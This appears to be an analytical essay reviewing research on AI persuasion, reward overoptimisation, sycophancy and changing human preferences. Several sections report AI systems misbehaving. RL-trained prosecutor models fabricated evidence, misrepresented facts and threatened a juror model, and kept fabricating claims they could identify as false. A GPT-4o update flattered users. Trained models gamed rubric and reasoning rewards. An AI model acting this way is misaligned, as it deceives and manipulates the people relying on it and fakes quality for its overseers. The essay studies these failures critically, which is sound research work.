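In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz with known answers to separate persuading people from informing them. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly told the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human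 partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

People got 70% of the questions right on their own, 82% when Claude argued for the correct answer, and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. In both cases, people followed Claude's advice more often than that of the paid human persuaders, so this measure alone doesn't distinguish teaching people from misleading them.

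On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human partners. Claude's lead then shrank by about one point per question, while human partners' influence held steady. At that rate, the lead would be about four points by the tenth question. In a later test, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the human level and lost about 0.8 points per question.

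The decline could have happened because people got bored with Claude's style or because they discovered that Claude was sometimes wrong. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) fits the second explanation better. It proposes that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with later attempts. For example, a shopper who has learned that "only one left" is a sales tactic no longer treats it as information about the stock. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes how the model has since inspired research in many fields.

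Unlike advertising wear-out, persuasion knowledge can come from a single discovery, and a shopper who has discovered a trick will still remember it after a long break. She may keep enjoying a clever advertisement that no longer persuades her.

The next table separates the two kinds of argument in the quiz.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human partners |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
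| Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change per question, right answers | −0.45 points (could be chance) | +0.24 points (could be chance) |
| Change per question, wrong answers | −1.58 points | −0.03 points (could be chance) |

Claude's influence fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but by only 0.45 when it argued for right ones. If people had just tired of its style, its influence should have faded evenly in both cases. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones, so an even fade would have meant a loss of about 1.3 points per question on right answers. Based on the published figures, the difference between the two slopes is roughly two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that it is real.

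The pattern suggests that people mostly became better at noticing when Claude was arguing for a wrong answer, perhaps because they had started to check its arguments against what they knew. Blanket distrust is another explanation that doesn't quite fit, because someone who ignores everything her partner says loses the good advice too.

Quiz takers also showed some general distrust of Claude. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where Claude argued for a wrong answer but the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% afterwards. With human partners, the figures were 60.0% and 59.1%. Well-informed people would have more of these experiences and would also follow bad advice less often, which could produce a gap like Claude's. But that should have produced a gap with human partners too, and their figures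 barely differed.

Style may still have played a part. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive sentence patterns and rhetorical devices. The average was 5.3 in Claude's conversations and 3.1 in the human ones. Readers could have learned to recognise these as tactics. But Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 from human partners, and longer texts have more room for repetition. DeepSeek was slightly more repetitive than Claude, yet lost influence a little more slowly. The quiz is also a poor test of what happens to a heavy user over months, because its ten questions contained only about 700 words of Claude's writing.

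The wording that worked at first may also have been the most likely to lose its effect once quiz takers found that Claude could be wrong. Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and these statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its overall lead of roughly 8. Confidence persuades partly because people take it as a sign of knowledge, and they can stop doing so when a confident claim turns out to be false. A developer who rewarded success on the first question would be measuring Claude's influence at its highest, before quiz takers had learned when to doubt it.

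### When only belief change counts

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n selection and examined which persuasion methods the model learned.

One study turned 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey court into a game. A small language model plays the prosecutor, and a larger one plays a juror. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence and has three turns to argue for a conviction. After each turn, the juror gives its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability from start to finish, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because the list is fixed, another model can check whether the prosecutor has invented any evidence.

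The researchers trained two prosecutor models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps. Against a stubborn juror who started with a 10% probability of convicting, the average rise in that probability went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Both ended close to the largest possible rise, 0.90.

The prosecutors also made up more evidence after training, going from about one piece per game against the stubborn juror to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies they used in each game rose by more than 25%. The researchers counted 11 such strategies, including misrepresenting evidence, making threats and pressuring the juror to change its belief. The prosecutors fabricated less against a less resistant juror, who started at 50%. The trained models also made up more facts in two games they had never practised, about selling a house and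 giving nutrition advice.

In 8,800 games, misrepresentation, fabrication and pressure were among the strategies most closely associated with a higher final probability of conviction, although nobody had told the models to lie. Logical argument was associated with it too, and the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest ways to win. Some fabrications may have been mistakes. When the researchers asked whether made-up claims were true, the trained models were worse than the untrained ones at recognising them as false, especially when asked in the middle of a case.

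Wei and colleagues tried several safeguards. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the smaller model and the second for the larger one.

| Safeguard | Effect on misaligned strategies | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Listing good and bad strategies in the prompt | Down 6% and 14% before reinforcement learning | The improvement faded during training |
| The list, plus practice on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Down 45% and 16% before reinforcement learning | Much of the improvement faded during training |
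| The list, plus a penalty for each misaligned strategy | Down 57% and 55% after training | Persuasion improved by only 27% and 26% |
| The list, the honest examples and the penalty | Down 72% and 60% after training | Persuasion improved by 31% and 49% |
| Training the model to detect fabrications | Almost none | The model detected them nearly perfectly but still used them |

With no safeguards, persuasion had improved by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The penalty therefore made the models much less persuasive, though combining it with honest examples recovered some of the loss. The penalty worked better against pressure and threats than against distortion of the facts.

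The failure of the last safeguard shows that a model can identify a claim as false and still make it if the reward favours false claims. Likewise, some models mentioned the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them.

The reductions may be overstated because the same model applied the penalty during training and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards. The prosecutors could have learned forms of dishonesty that this model tends to miss. Human readers or a different model could check for that.

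The juror was a language model, so it is also unclear how far the result applies to people. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study weren't more persuaded when a model was told to make things up, so people may reward fabrication less than the juror did. Using their reward model reduced accuracy by only about two points, but it selected from 12 replies and wasn't used to train the persuading model. No experiment described here has combined strong reinforcement learning with measured changes in people's beliefs.

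People may resist a dishonest persuader better when they can check its claims and meet it repeatedly. The quiz takers had ten chances to notice that Claude was sometimes wrong, and many had enough general knowledge to do so. Someone who receives a single letter about a lifeboat station she has never visited has neither advantage.

### Training on advertising clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained on the behavior of large numbers of people. AdLlama rewrites advertisers' own text. An advertiser might type a line inviting people to a bookshop, for example, and then choose among the model's versions.

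Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several texts with the same picture and the same target audience. The researchers turned these old tests into pairs, marked the text with the higher click rate as the winner, and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on them. Each text's click rate came from thousands of users, who didn't know they were rating anything. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and added a length penalty because the model tended to write overly long text.

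This avoids the difference between what raters say and what customers do, but it introduces other problems. Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so different texts may have reached somewhat different people. Jiang and colleagues also used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, because purchases are rare and give a much noisier signal. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of phone notifications, notes that a manipulative message can get many clicks and still be a poor one. An example is a notification that falsely warns that only one item is left.

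Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Over ten weeks in early 2024, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so training on clicks probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

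Better wording may not explain the whole increase in click rate. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 versions of their text on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group. Facebook shows the most successful versions more often, so having more versions could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. Still, advertisers presumably used more suggestions because they liked them, which is a modest sign of quality.

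The published result can't show whether the gain lasted, because the analysis adds up each advertiser's clicks over the whole ten weeks. A steady 6.7% gain and a gain that began at 12% and fell to almost nothing could produce much the same total. The researchers trained the reward model on past advertisements and didn't update it with clicks on AdLlama's own text. They suggest doing so in future, partly to help the system adapt to new trends.

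Even a weekly breakdown might have missed wear-out. Meta assigned advertisers, not users, to the two models, so the same user could see text from both. AdLlama's suggestions would also have been only part of what anyone saw on Facebook. If every advertiser used the model, people would see its style far more often, and phrases that had attracted clicks by standing out might stop attracting them. Jiang and colleagues say future work should consider the variety of advertisements across the platform.

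Agrawal reports one comparison over time, but it is weak evidence. According to the survey, which gives no source for the range, notifications built from fixed templates typically lose 15% to 25% of their click rate within 30 days. The survey also cites PushGen, a system whose model-written notifications still had 18% more engagement than templates after four weeks with the same users. But PushGen also favoured messages unlike those a user had recently received, so its advantage may have lasted because of that variety, which a model trained on clicks alone does not favour.

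To find out whether people tire of AdLlama's style, Meta would have to vary how many of its ads each user sees and follow the same users for months. It would also need to record purchases and returns, since a customer who clicks on a misleading ad may not discover the problem until the product arrives.

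## What happens when taste moves during training

A reward model trained on past choices, as AdLlama's was, can misjudge new kinds of text (a lack of robustness) or become outdated as readers' taste changes (a lack of stability). Collecting new votes usually helps with the first problem. But if readers' taste depends on what the language model has been writing, new votes can make the language model switch back and forth between styles.

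### How far a developer can trust the score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human votes are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human voters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for about 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised language models against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

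Simple formulas fitted the gold score well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(g - h\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(g - h \log d)$$

Here $g$ reflects how much early optimisation helps, and $h$ reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at $d = g/2h$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

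Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

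Later work has tied the peak more closely to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that grows with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peaks very well, though for the smallest reward model plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%, so a developer who wanted to optimise much harder would need vastly more comparisons.

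Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

The usual remedy is to collect new votes on the current model's outputs and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement learning run into $k$ such rounds should add $h\,d \log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two should help as much as going from two to four. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation decreased, but no method eliminated it, and most gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the votes from all rounds so far worked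 best.

Retraining can also reinforce a reward model's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen when a language model exploits those errors and also supplies the data for the next reward model. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. A reward model that can't distinguish a striking image from a stock one might not learn the difference, however many new votes it is trained on.

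The gold model's standard stayed fixed in the experiments that used one, so it would give the thousandth story with the same premise the same score as the first. The results therefore apply to a reward model that imperfectly represents a fixed target, and they don't account for changes in readers' taste.

### Votes for length and flattery

Real voters introduce errors that a gold model doesn't capture. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. In August 2024, its organisers estimated how models would rank if their answers had the same length and the same numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, by adding these features to the Bradley–Terry formula. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

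A long answer may win because it contains more, so the correction probably removes some real quality too. Termignon and colleagues similarly note that on the French site, longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes even when their information is no better, but that this effect is hard to separate from what people genuinely like. They add that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully.

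In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked around thirtieth. The organisers published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, in which many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. This is weak evidence against robustness, because voters did choose those answers, but it is better evidence that an answer can win a quick comparison without being good.

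Correcting for length doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimisation either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed how win rates varied with KL divergence, but the overoptimisation remained and may have got worse. After such a correction, a model can still exploit other features that the reward overvalues.

Flattery is one such feature. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and within days users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas and endorsing doubtful decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said in two posts that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery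 in check, and that user ratings had probably made the flattery worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no launch test specifically for flattery. OpenAI later called the decision to launch a mistake.

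*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had described this risk a year earlier. If people judge an answer only after reading it, training rewards whatever makes them approve, including flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

OpenAI also said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That suggests a failure of stability, but three days is very little time for taste to change, and OpenAI published no ratings from the same users before and after they tired of the flattery. The episode fits a failure of validity at least as well, because people gave a thumbs-up to answers that were pleasant but bad for them. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots is much better evidence that how much people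 like a chatbot changes over time.

### Two styles and a moving target

A simple example shows what can happen when readers respond to how common a style is. Suppose a text in style A is worth 1.0 to readers when the style is fresh, and a text in style B is worth 0.8. Each style loses 0.5 times its share of what people read. If $a$ is the share written in style A, then

$$v_A = 1.0 - 0.5a \qquad\qquad v_B = 0.8 - 0.5(1 - a)$$

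| Share in style A | Value of an A text | Value of a B text | Average value of what people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

First-exposure judgements favour A, so a developer who optimises hard for them will produce a model that writes only in style A. Readers then get 0.5 from each text. This can happen even if the reward model predicts the original votes perfectly.

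The developer might notice the complaints and collect fresh votes. Readers surrounded by style A now prefer B, by 0.8 to 0.5. If the developer retrains fully on those votes, the model writes only in style B, which is soon worth 0.3, and readers vote for A again. The model keeps alternating between the two styles, and readers get 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 they would have got if the developer had kept the first model.

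Gradual updating avoids the swings. The gap in value between the styles is $v_A - v_B = 0.7 - a$, where $a$ is A's share. If the developer changes that share by half the gap in each round, it falls from 100% to 85%, then 77.5%, then about 74%, and settles at 70%, where the styles are equally good and the developer has no reason to change it further.

The strength of the KL penalty affects whether the model settles on a stable mix of styles. Suppose the developer uses the gap in value as the gap in reward and retrains each time from a starting model that writes both styles equally often. The exact solution then sets A's next share to $\sigma\big((0.7 - a)/\beta\big)$, where $a$ is its current share and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the share settles at 54%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it eventually alternates between more than 99% and about 5%. Strong optimisation can therefore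 do harm here even when every vote is recent and accurate.

Gradual updating still settles at 70% A, although the best result is 60%. At 70%, one more A text is worth 0.65 to its reader, but it also makes every other A text slightly staler. This lowers their total value by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, for a net gain of 0.30. One more B text is also worth 0.65 to its reader, but it lowers the total value of the other B texts by only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for a net gain of 0.50. Replacing some A texts with B texts therefore helps until the net gains are equal, at 60% A. Gradual updating misses this improvement because it counts only what each text is worth to its own reader and ignores the effect on other texts.

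At the best mix, a rater who compares an A text with a B text will still prefer A, by 0.70 to 0.60. Her vote is right about those two texts but leaves out the effect on everything else people read, so a developer who follows such votes will always end up with too many A texts.

In this example, the drift lowers value by only 0.01, while the swings lower it by about 0.25. Even with other fresh values, gradual updating could never fall more than about 0.06 below the best mix, as long as each style loses 0.5 times its share. So avoiding the swings matters far more than finding the best mix.

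Researchers call this kind of loop performative prediction, because using a model changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a developer who retrains on the new data soon faces the same problem again. Here, the 70% mix is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best response to the conditions it creates. The 60% mix is performatively optimal, meaning that no other mix does better once each mix's effects on readers are included.

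The example assumes that readers respond and forget immediately, and its numbers are invented. But swings also appear in a more detailed simulation by Curmei and colleagues, in which a user reacts to how much better or worse an item is than she has come to expect. A recommender that always picked her current favourite raised her expectations until the item could no longer exceed them. Her interest then collapsed, and the cycle began again with another item. The team had no data from a real recommender and knew of no psychological experiments that had found such cycles.

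### When readers come to like what they get

Exposure can also increase liking, as in the mere-exposure effect. If each style in the example gained 0.5 times its share instead of losing it, A's lead over B would be $a - 0.3$. If A started with more than 30% of what people read, votes would favour it more and more until the model wrote nothing else. If A started below 30%, B would take over instead. Readers' liking for B would then be 1.3, though their liking for A would have reached 1.5 if A had taken over. New votes would never reveal the mistake, because readers would by then prefer B.

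Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled a loop in which users pick their favourites from an AI system's outputs, the developer trains the next version on those picks, and the users' taste moves towards whatever the new version produces. They proved that with training only on these picks, a kind of output with a large enough head start displaces all others. In a test with an image generator and a simulated user who initially liked aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over when the simulated user initially liked cats instead.

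Repeated selection of the user's favourites caused most of the collapse, and changing taste contributed less than the paper's title suggests. In the main experiment, the simulated user's taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or at most 18% over the whole run. So if a model's output narrows, that doesn't prove its users' taste has changed. When 90% of the training images in each round came from a fixed, balanced collection of real images, the mix stayed nearly even whichever taste the user started with.

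Repeated exposure to a writing style could plausibly make readers like it more or less. Experiments on repeated exposure often find that liking rises before it falls, so readers might first settle into a style and later tire of it. A developer who collects votes during the rise will see growing approval, which is a poor predictor of how readers will feel later.

### What old votes are worth

If taste changes over time, a reward model trained on all past votes will learn an average of old and new tastes. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to give older votes less weight. In one version, each vote lost 5% of its weight per time step, so its weight halved in about 14 steps. The researchers simulated a change of taste by labelling earlier pairs with one automated judge and later pairs with another. When the two judges disagreed on most pairs and the change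 came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old taste, and the new method predicted the later judge's choices up to 20 percentage points more accurately. When taste stayed the same, the two methods did about equally well.

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every old vote at full weight. Their gold model's standard never changed, so old votes were as accurate as new ones. Son and colleagues built their data so that many old votes were wrong by the current standard, so the two results may not conflict.

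Neither experiment covers a change in taste that the model itself causes. In the two-style example, votes from before A became common no longer reflect what readers want, but they show how much readers like A when it is rare, which the developer needs to know before cutting back on it. Giving old votes very little weight would be close to full retraining and would produce similar swings. A better reward model would treat each vote as depending on what the reader had recently read.

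### Whose taste should count

Suppose a reader loved opening A in January but can't stand its style by June. A developer choosing what the model should write in July has to decide which of these judgements to follow. Carroll and colleagues studied such choices by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the AI system's actions change that state. If no course of action is best by all of those reward functions, the mathematics doesn't determine what the system should do, and someone has to decide which of her judgements counts.

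In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would enjoy them if he became a believer. The first such video scores −100 by his present taste, and each later one scores +100 by his new taste. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement to use:

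| Whose judgement counts | Argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | She is the one living through it | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores any objection she had before the system changed her |
| The person at the start | Seems to remove the reason to change her | Can trap her in tastes she would have outgrown |
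| The person as she would have become without the AI | Lets her taste develop | Gives up on helping her improve it further |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Rules out influence altogether | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| The person now, about the next response only | Leaves no room for long-term schemes | Clickbait pays off immediately |
| Whichever version of her has the "correct" taste | Ignores judgements known to be mistaken | Someone has to say which taste is correct |
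| Every version of her, who must all find the AI at least as good as inaction | Protects each version from harm | Inaction may be the only option that passes |

They compare ordinary RLHF with two of these. The first is judgement at the end, because people rate an answer after reading it, and the second is judgement of the next response only.

The best argument for using the reader's January taste is that the model had not yet shaped it. If later approval counts for more, a developer benefits from making readers less demanding, and a reader who has seen only chatbot stories for a year may have forgotten what else she enjoyed. The argument for using her June taste is that she has learned what the style is like after hundreds of texts, and she is the one who will have to read the next hundred. Hume would also trust her more if practice had taught her to spot an empty image.

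Ordinary boredom may not require a choice between the two. A reader who enjoys the first secretive river and groans at the fiftieth hasn't necessarily changed her standards. She could have agreed in January that fifty would be too many. Her judgements in both months fit one lasting preference that depends on both the text and what she has read before, just as the values of A and B in the example follow from fixed formulas. A developer who models that preference can serve her in both months with the same mix of styles.

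The hard cases are those where exposure changes what a reader cares about. Someone who learns to recognise shallow sentiment and someone who comes to depend on flattery have both changed their standards, but we can't tell from their votes alone that the first change is an improvement and the second a loss. It seems reasonable to trust a reader's later judgement more if she would endorse how she came to hold it, for example by reading widely, and less if she would be dismayed to find out. Deciding which changes to trust is a moral judgement, which more preference data can inform but can't replace.

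### Whether taste moves too slowly to matter

One objection is that developers will rarely face this problem. Fashions in first names take years to change, most people read plenty besides chatbot text, and developers often replace their models within months. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots were still ahead after four weeks. Developers who collect votes in weekly batches would see only a small change from one batch to the next.

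The objection is right about the swings. Suppose readers' boredom depends on a memory of past reading that starts at an even split and moves only 5% of the way towards the current mix each round. A developer who retrains fully each round will produce only A for about ten rounds, until the remembered share of A passes 70%. After that, an occasional round of B brings it back down. Over time, about 70% of the rounds are in style A and both styles are worth about 0.65, so taste that changes slowly has much the same effect as gradual updating.

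But this works only if the developer keeps collecting votes. If the developer trained the model only once, on the early votes, it would keep writing in style A, and its value to readers would fall from 0.75 towards 0.5. The decline might take years and be too slow to cause alarm in any one week. Many developers reuse old judgements, such as those in UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023. A new model also relieves readers' boredom only if it writes differently, and models from different companies have been growing more alike in their ideas.

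A slower change in taste doesn't prevent lock-in either. When Wei, Xie and colleagues varied how fast the simulated user's taste moved, this mainly affected the speed of the drift, and one kind of image still took over.

A stronger version of the objection is that the effect may be small as well as slow. With fresh values of 1.0 and 0.8, voters would still prefer style A at any share if each style's value fell by less than 0.2 times its share. If the drop were less than 0.1 times its share, a model that wrote only in style A would also be best for readers, and the developer could safely rely on first-exposure votes. Nobody appears to have measured this loss for prose. Measuring it would require varying how much of a style people read, because a single comparison of two texts can't measure it.

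## Ways to repair the signal

Most proposed repairs strengthen only one or two of the four conditions. Better judges can improve validity, for example, but their choices won't predict boredom if they too read each story only once.

### Expert judges

Replacing crowdworkers with expert readers mainly addresses validity. Experienced readers notice faults that newcomers miss, as the MFA writers did with clichés. They may also agree with one another more, as those writers did about quality.

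For *Rewarding Creativity*, a team at Alibaba had professional screenwriters choose the better story in more than 4,000 training pairs and 500 test pairs. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each training pair twice, once in each order. Its choice matched the screenwriters' both times in about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third. Random guessing would have matched both times in a quarter of the pairs, so this AI judge was a poor substitute for the experts.

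Expert judgements are expensive, so the team added training pairs on which several AI models gave the same verdict whichever option came first. An appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, which makes it hard to tell how much the resulting preferences reflect the screenwriters' taste.

Careful annotation doesn't eliminate disagreement either. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 350 creative-writing samples and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. If the annotators split two to one on the rest, pairs of annotators agreed about 73% of the time on average.

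Even when experts agree, their taste may differ from that of the intended audience. General readers liked many of the AI passages that the MFA writers rejected, so a bedtime-story app trained on screenwriters' preferences might please fewer parents.

### Reward models that give reasons

Developers hope that reward models will be more robust if they write out reasons before giving a verdict, because a model that has to discuss plot and character may be less likely to overrate a text for being long or ornate. Results on WritingPreferenceBench did not settle whether this works for matters of taste.

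The Alibaba team first trained its reward model to imitate Gemini's written reasons for the 1,400 pairs, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. On the screenwriters' 500 test pairs, the largest version scored 68.3%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model built from the same language model scored 54.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0%. The reasoning model's lead over the Bradley–Terry model may not come entirely from reasoning, because only the reasoning model was trained on Gemini's explanations.

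A formula from *Rubric Curriculum RL* helps to show what better judgement is worth. Suppose a language model writes two stories and a judge picks one. Compared with picking at random, the average gain in quality is

$$\text{gain} = \mu\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two stories, and $\nu$ is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories differ by 10 points on average, and the judge is equally accurate on all pairs, an accuracy of 54.1% gives a gain of 0.41 points and an accuracy of 68.3% gives 1.83. Raising accuracy by 14 percentage points therefore more than quadruples the gain, provided that the screenwriters' choices reflect quality. When every story is equally good, $\mu$ is zero, so even a perfect judge gives no gain.

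The Alibaba team then used the reasoning model to train a story-writing model. When only the reward model differed, people preferred its stories to those from Bradley–Terry training 62.7% of the time. The story-writing model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%, but it had received extra pretraining on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, so the reward model accounts for only part of that lead.

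A reward model can also make the right choice for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues broke people's explanations of their choices into separate points and measured how many a model's reasons matched. In one case, two OpenAI models compared two sets of advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters, and both chose the set that people preferred. The o3 model's explanation cited the other set's failure to keep to the limit or include the app's name, and matched three of the four human points. The smaller o3-mini's explanation credited the emojis and layout and matched none. Across all the test cases, even the best models matched only about 40% of the human points.

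Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of matching points on creative writing from 24% to 17%. The share of reasons that praised one text without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, presumably because such reasons earned the same reward as careful checking. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for human-like reasons, so that a lucky guess earned little. The share of matching points on creative writing then reached 25%, barely above the original 24%.

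The combined reward still produced a better language model by one measure. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, an automatic benchmark, the model scored 69.1% after training with the combined reward and 62.0% after training with verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the constraints in many creative prompts, such as word limits and required elements. These constraints are the easiest parts of a creative task to check, so the model may have become better at following instructions without writing better prose.

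Reasoning does little to address disagreement between readers, because the model still gives one verdict for all of them. It also doesn't help with stability if the model analyses each story as though nobody had read the previous fifty.

### Splitting quality into criteria

A rubric lists the qualities a judge should look for, such as a coherent plot or natural dialogue. It can improve validity by making the standard explicit. It can also settle disagreements that arise only because one judge is thinking about plot and another about style, though someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

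A fixed rubric is easy to game. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, scores on a fixed rubric rose steadily during training, but the stories soon stopped improving. Models trained on a single criterion kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

Their remedy was to keep changing the criteria for the reward. They first rewarded stories for following the prompt, then added another criterion every 100 steps, ending with originality as the thirteenth. The newest criterion carried half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on each criterion. A story's reward was the weighted share of comparisons it won. Training used no human judgements, so people influenced it only through the wording of the criteria.

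The researchers also tested the method's two parts separately, using GPT-5.2 to compare each trained model's stories with those of the original 4-billion-parameter model.

| | Stories scored one at a time | Stories compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Comparing stories in pairs accounted for most of the improvement. Adding criteria gradually probably helped a little, since three runs with the criteria in random order scored 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. On health advice, where criteria such as whether an answer lists side effects are easier to check, scoring answers one at a time worked almost as well as comparing them in pairs.

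Three professional annotators then compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is good evidence that rubric training improved a small model. The annotators saw only stories from the gradual method and the original model, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer the gradual method to a fixed rubric.

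### When a rubric becomes a formula

In one of the trained model's sample stories, a minister tells a diplomatic envoy on a distant colony, "Understanding is not a bridge. It is a mirror." Soon afterwards the envoy decides that division "is not a failure. It is a choice." The story uses this "not X, it is Y" pattern about ten times in roughly 1,000 words, compared with about five times in the original model's story for the same prompt. This shows that a model can do well under this rubric and still use the pattern often, though one pair of stories can't show that training caused the increase.

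The rubric included a criterion against moralising conclusions, but the judge was a copy of the original model, which writes such lines itself and may have counted them as depth. Another criterion was that endings be satisfying or thought-provoking, and a line about bridges and mirrors can seem to meet it on first reading.

Better judges would remove some of these lines but not the underlying problem. If a criterion rewards engaging openings, the model will learn which kind scores well most reliably and use it everywhere. Each opening may deserve its score, but a reader who has seen fifty of them will recognise the formula.

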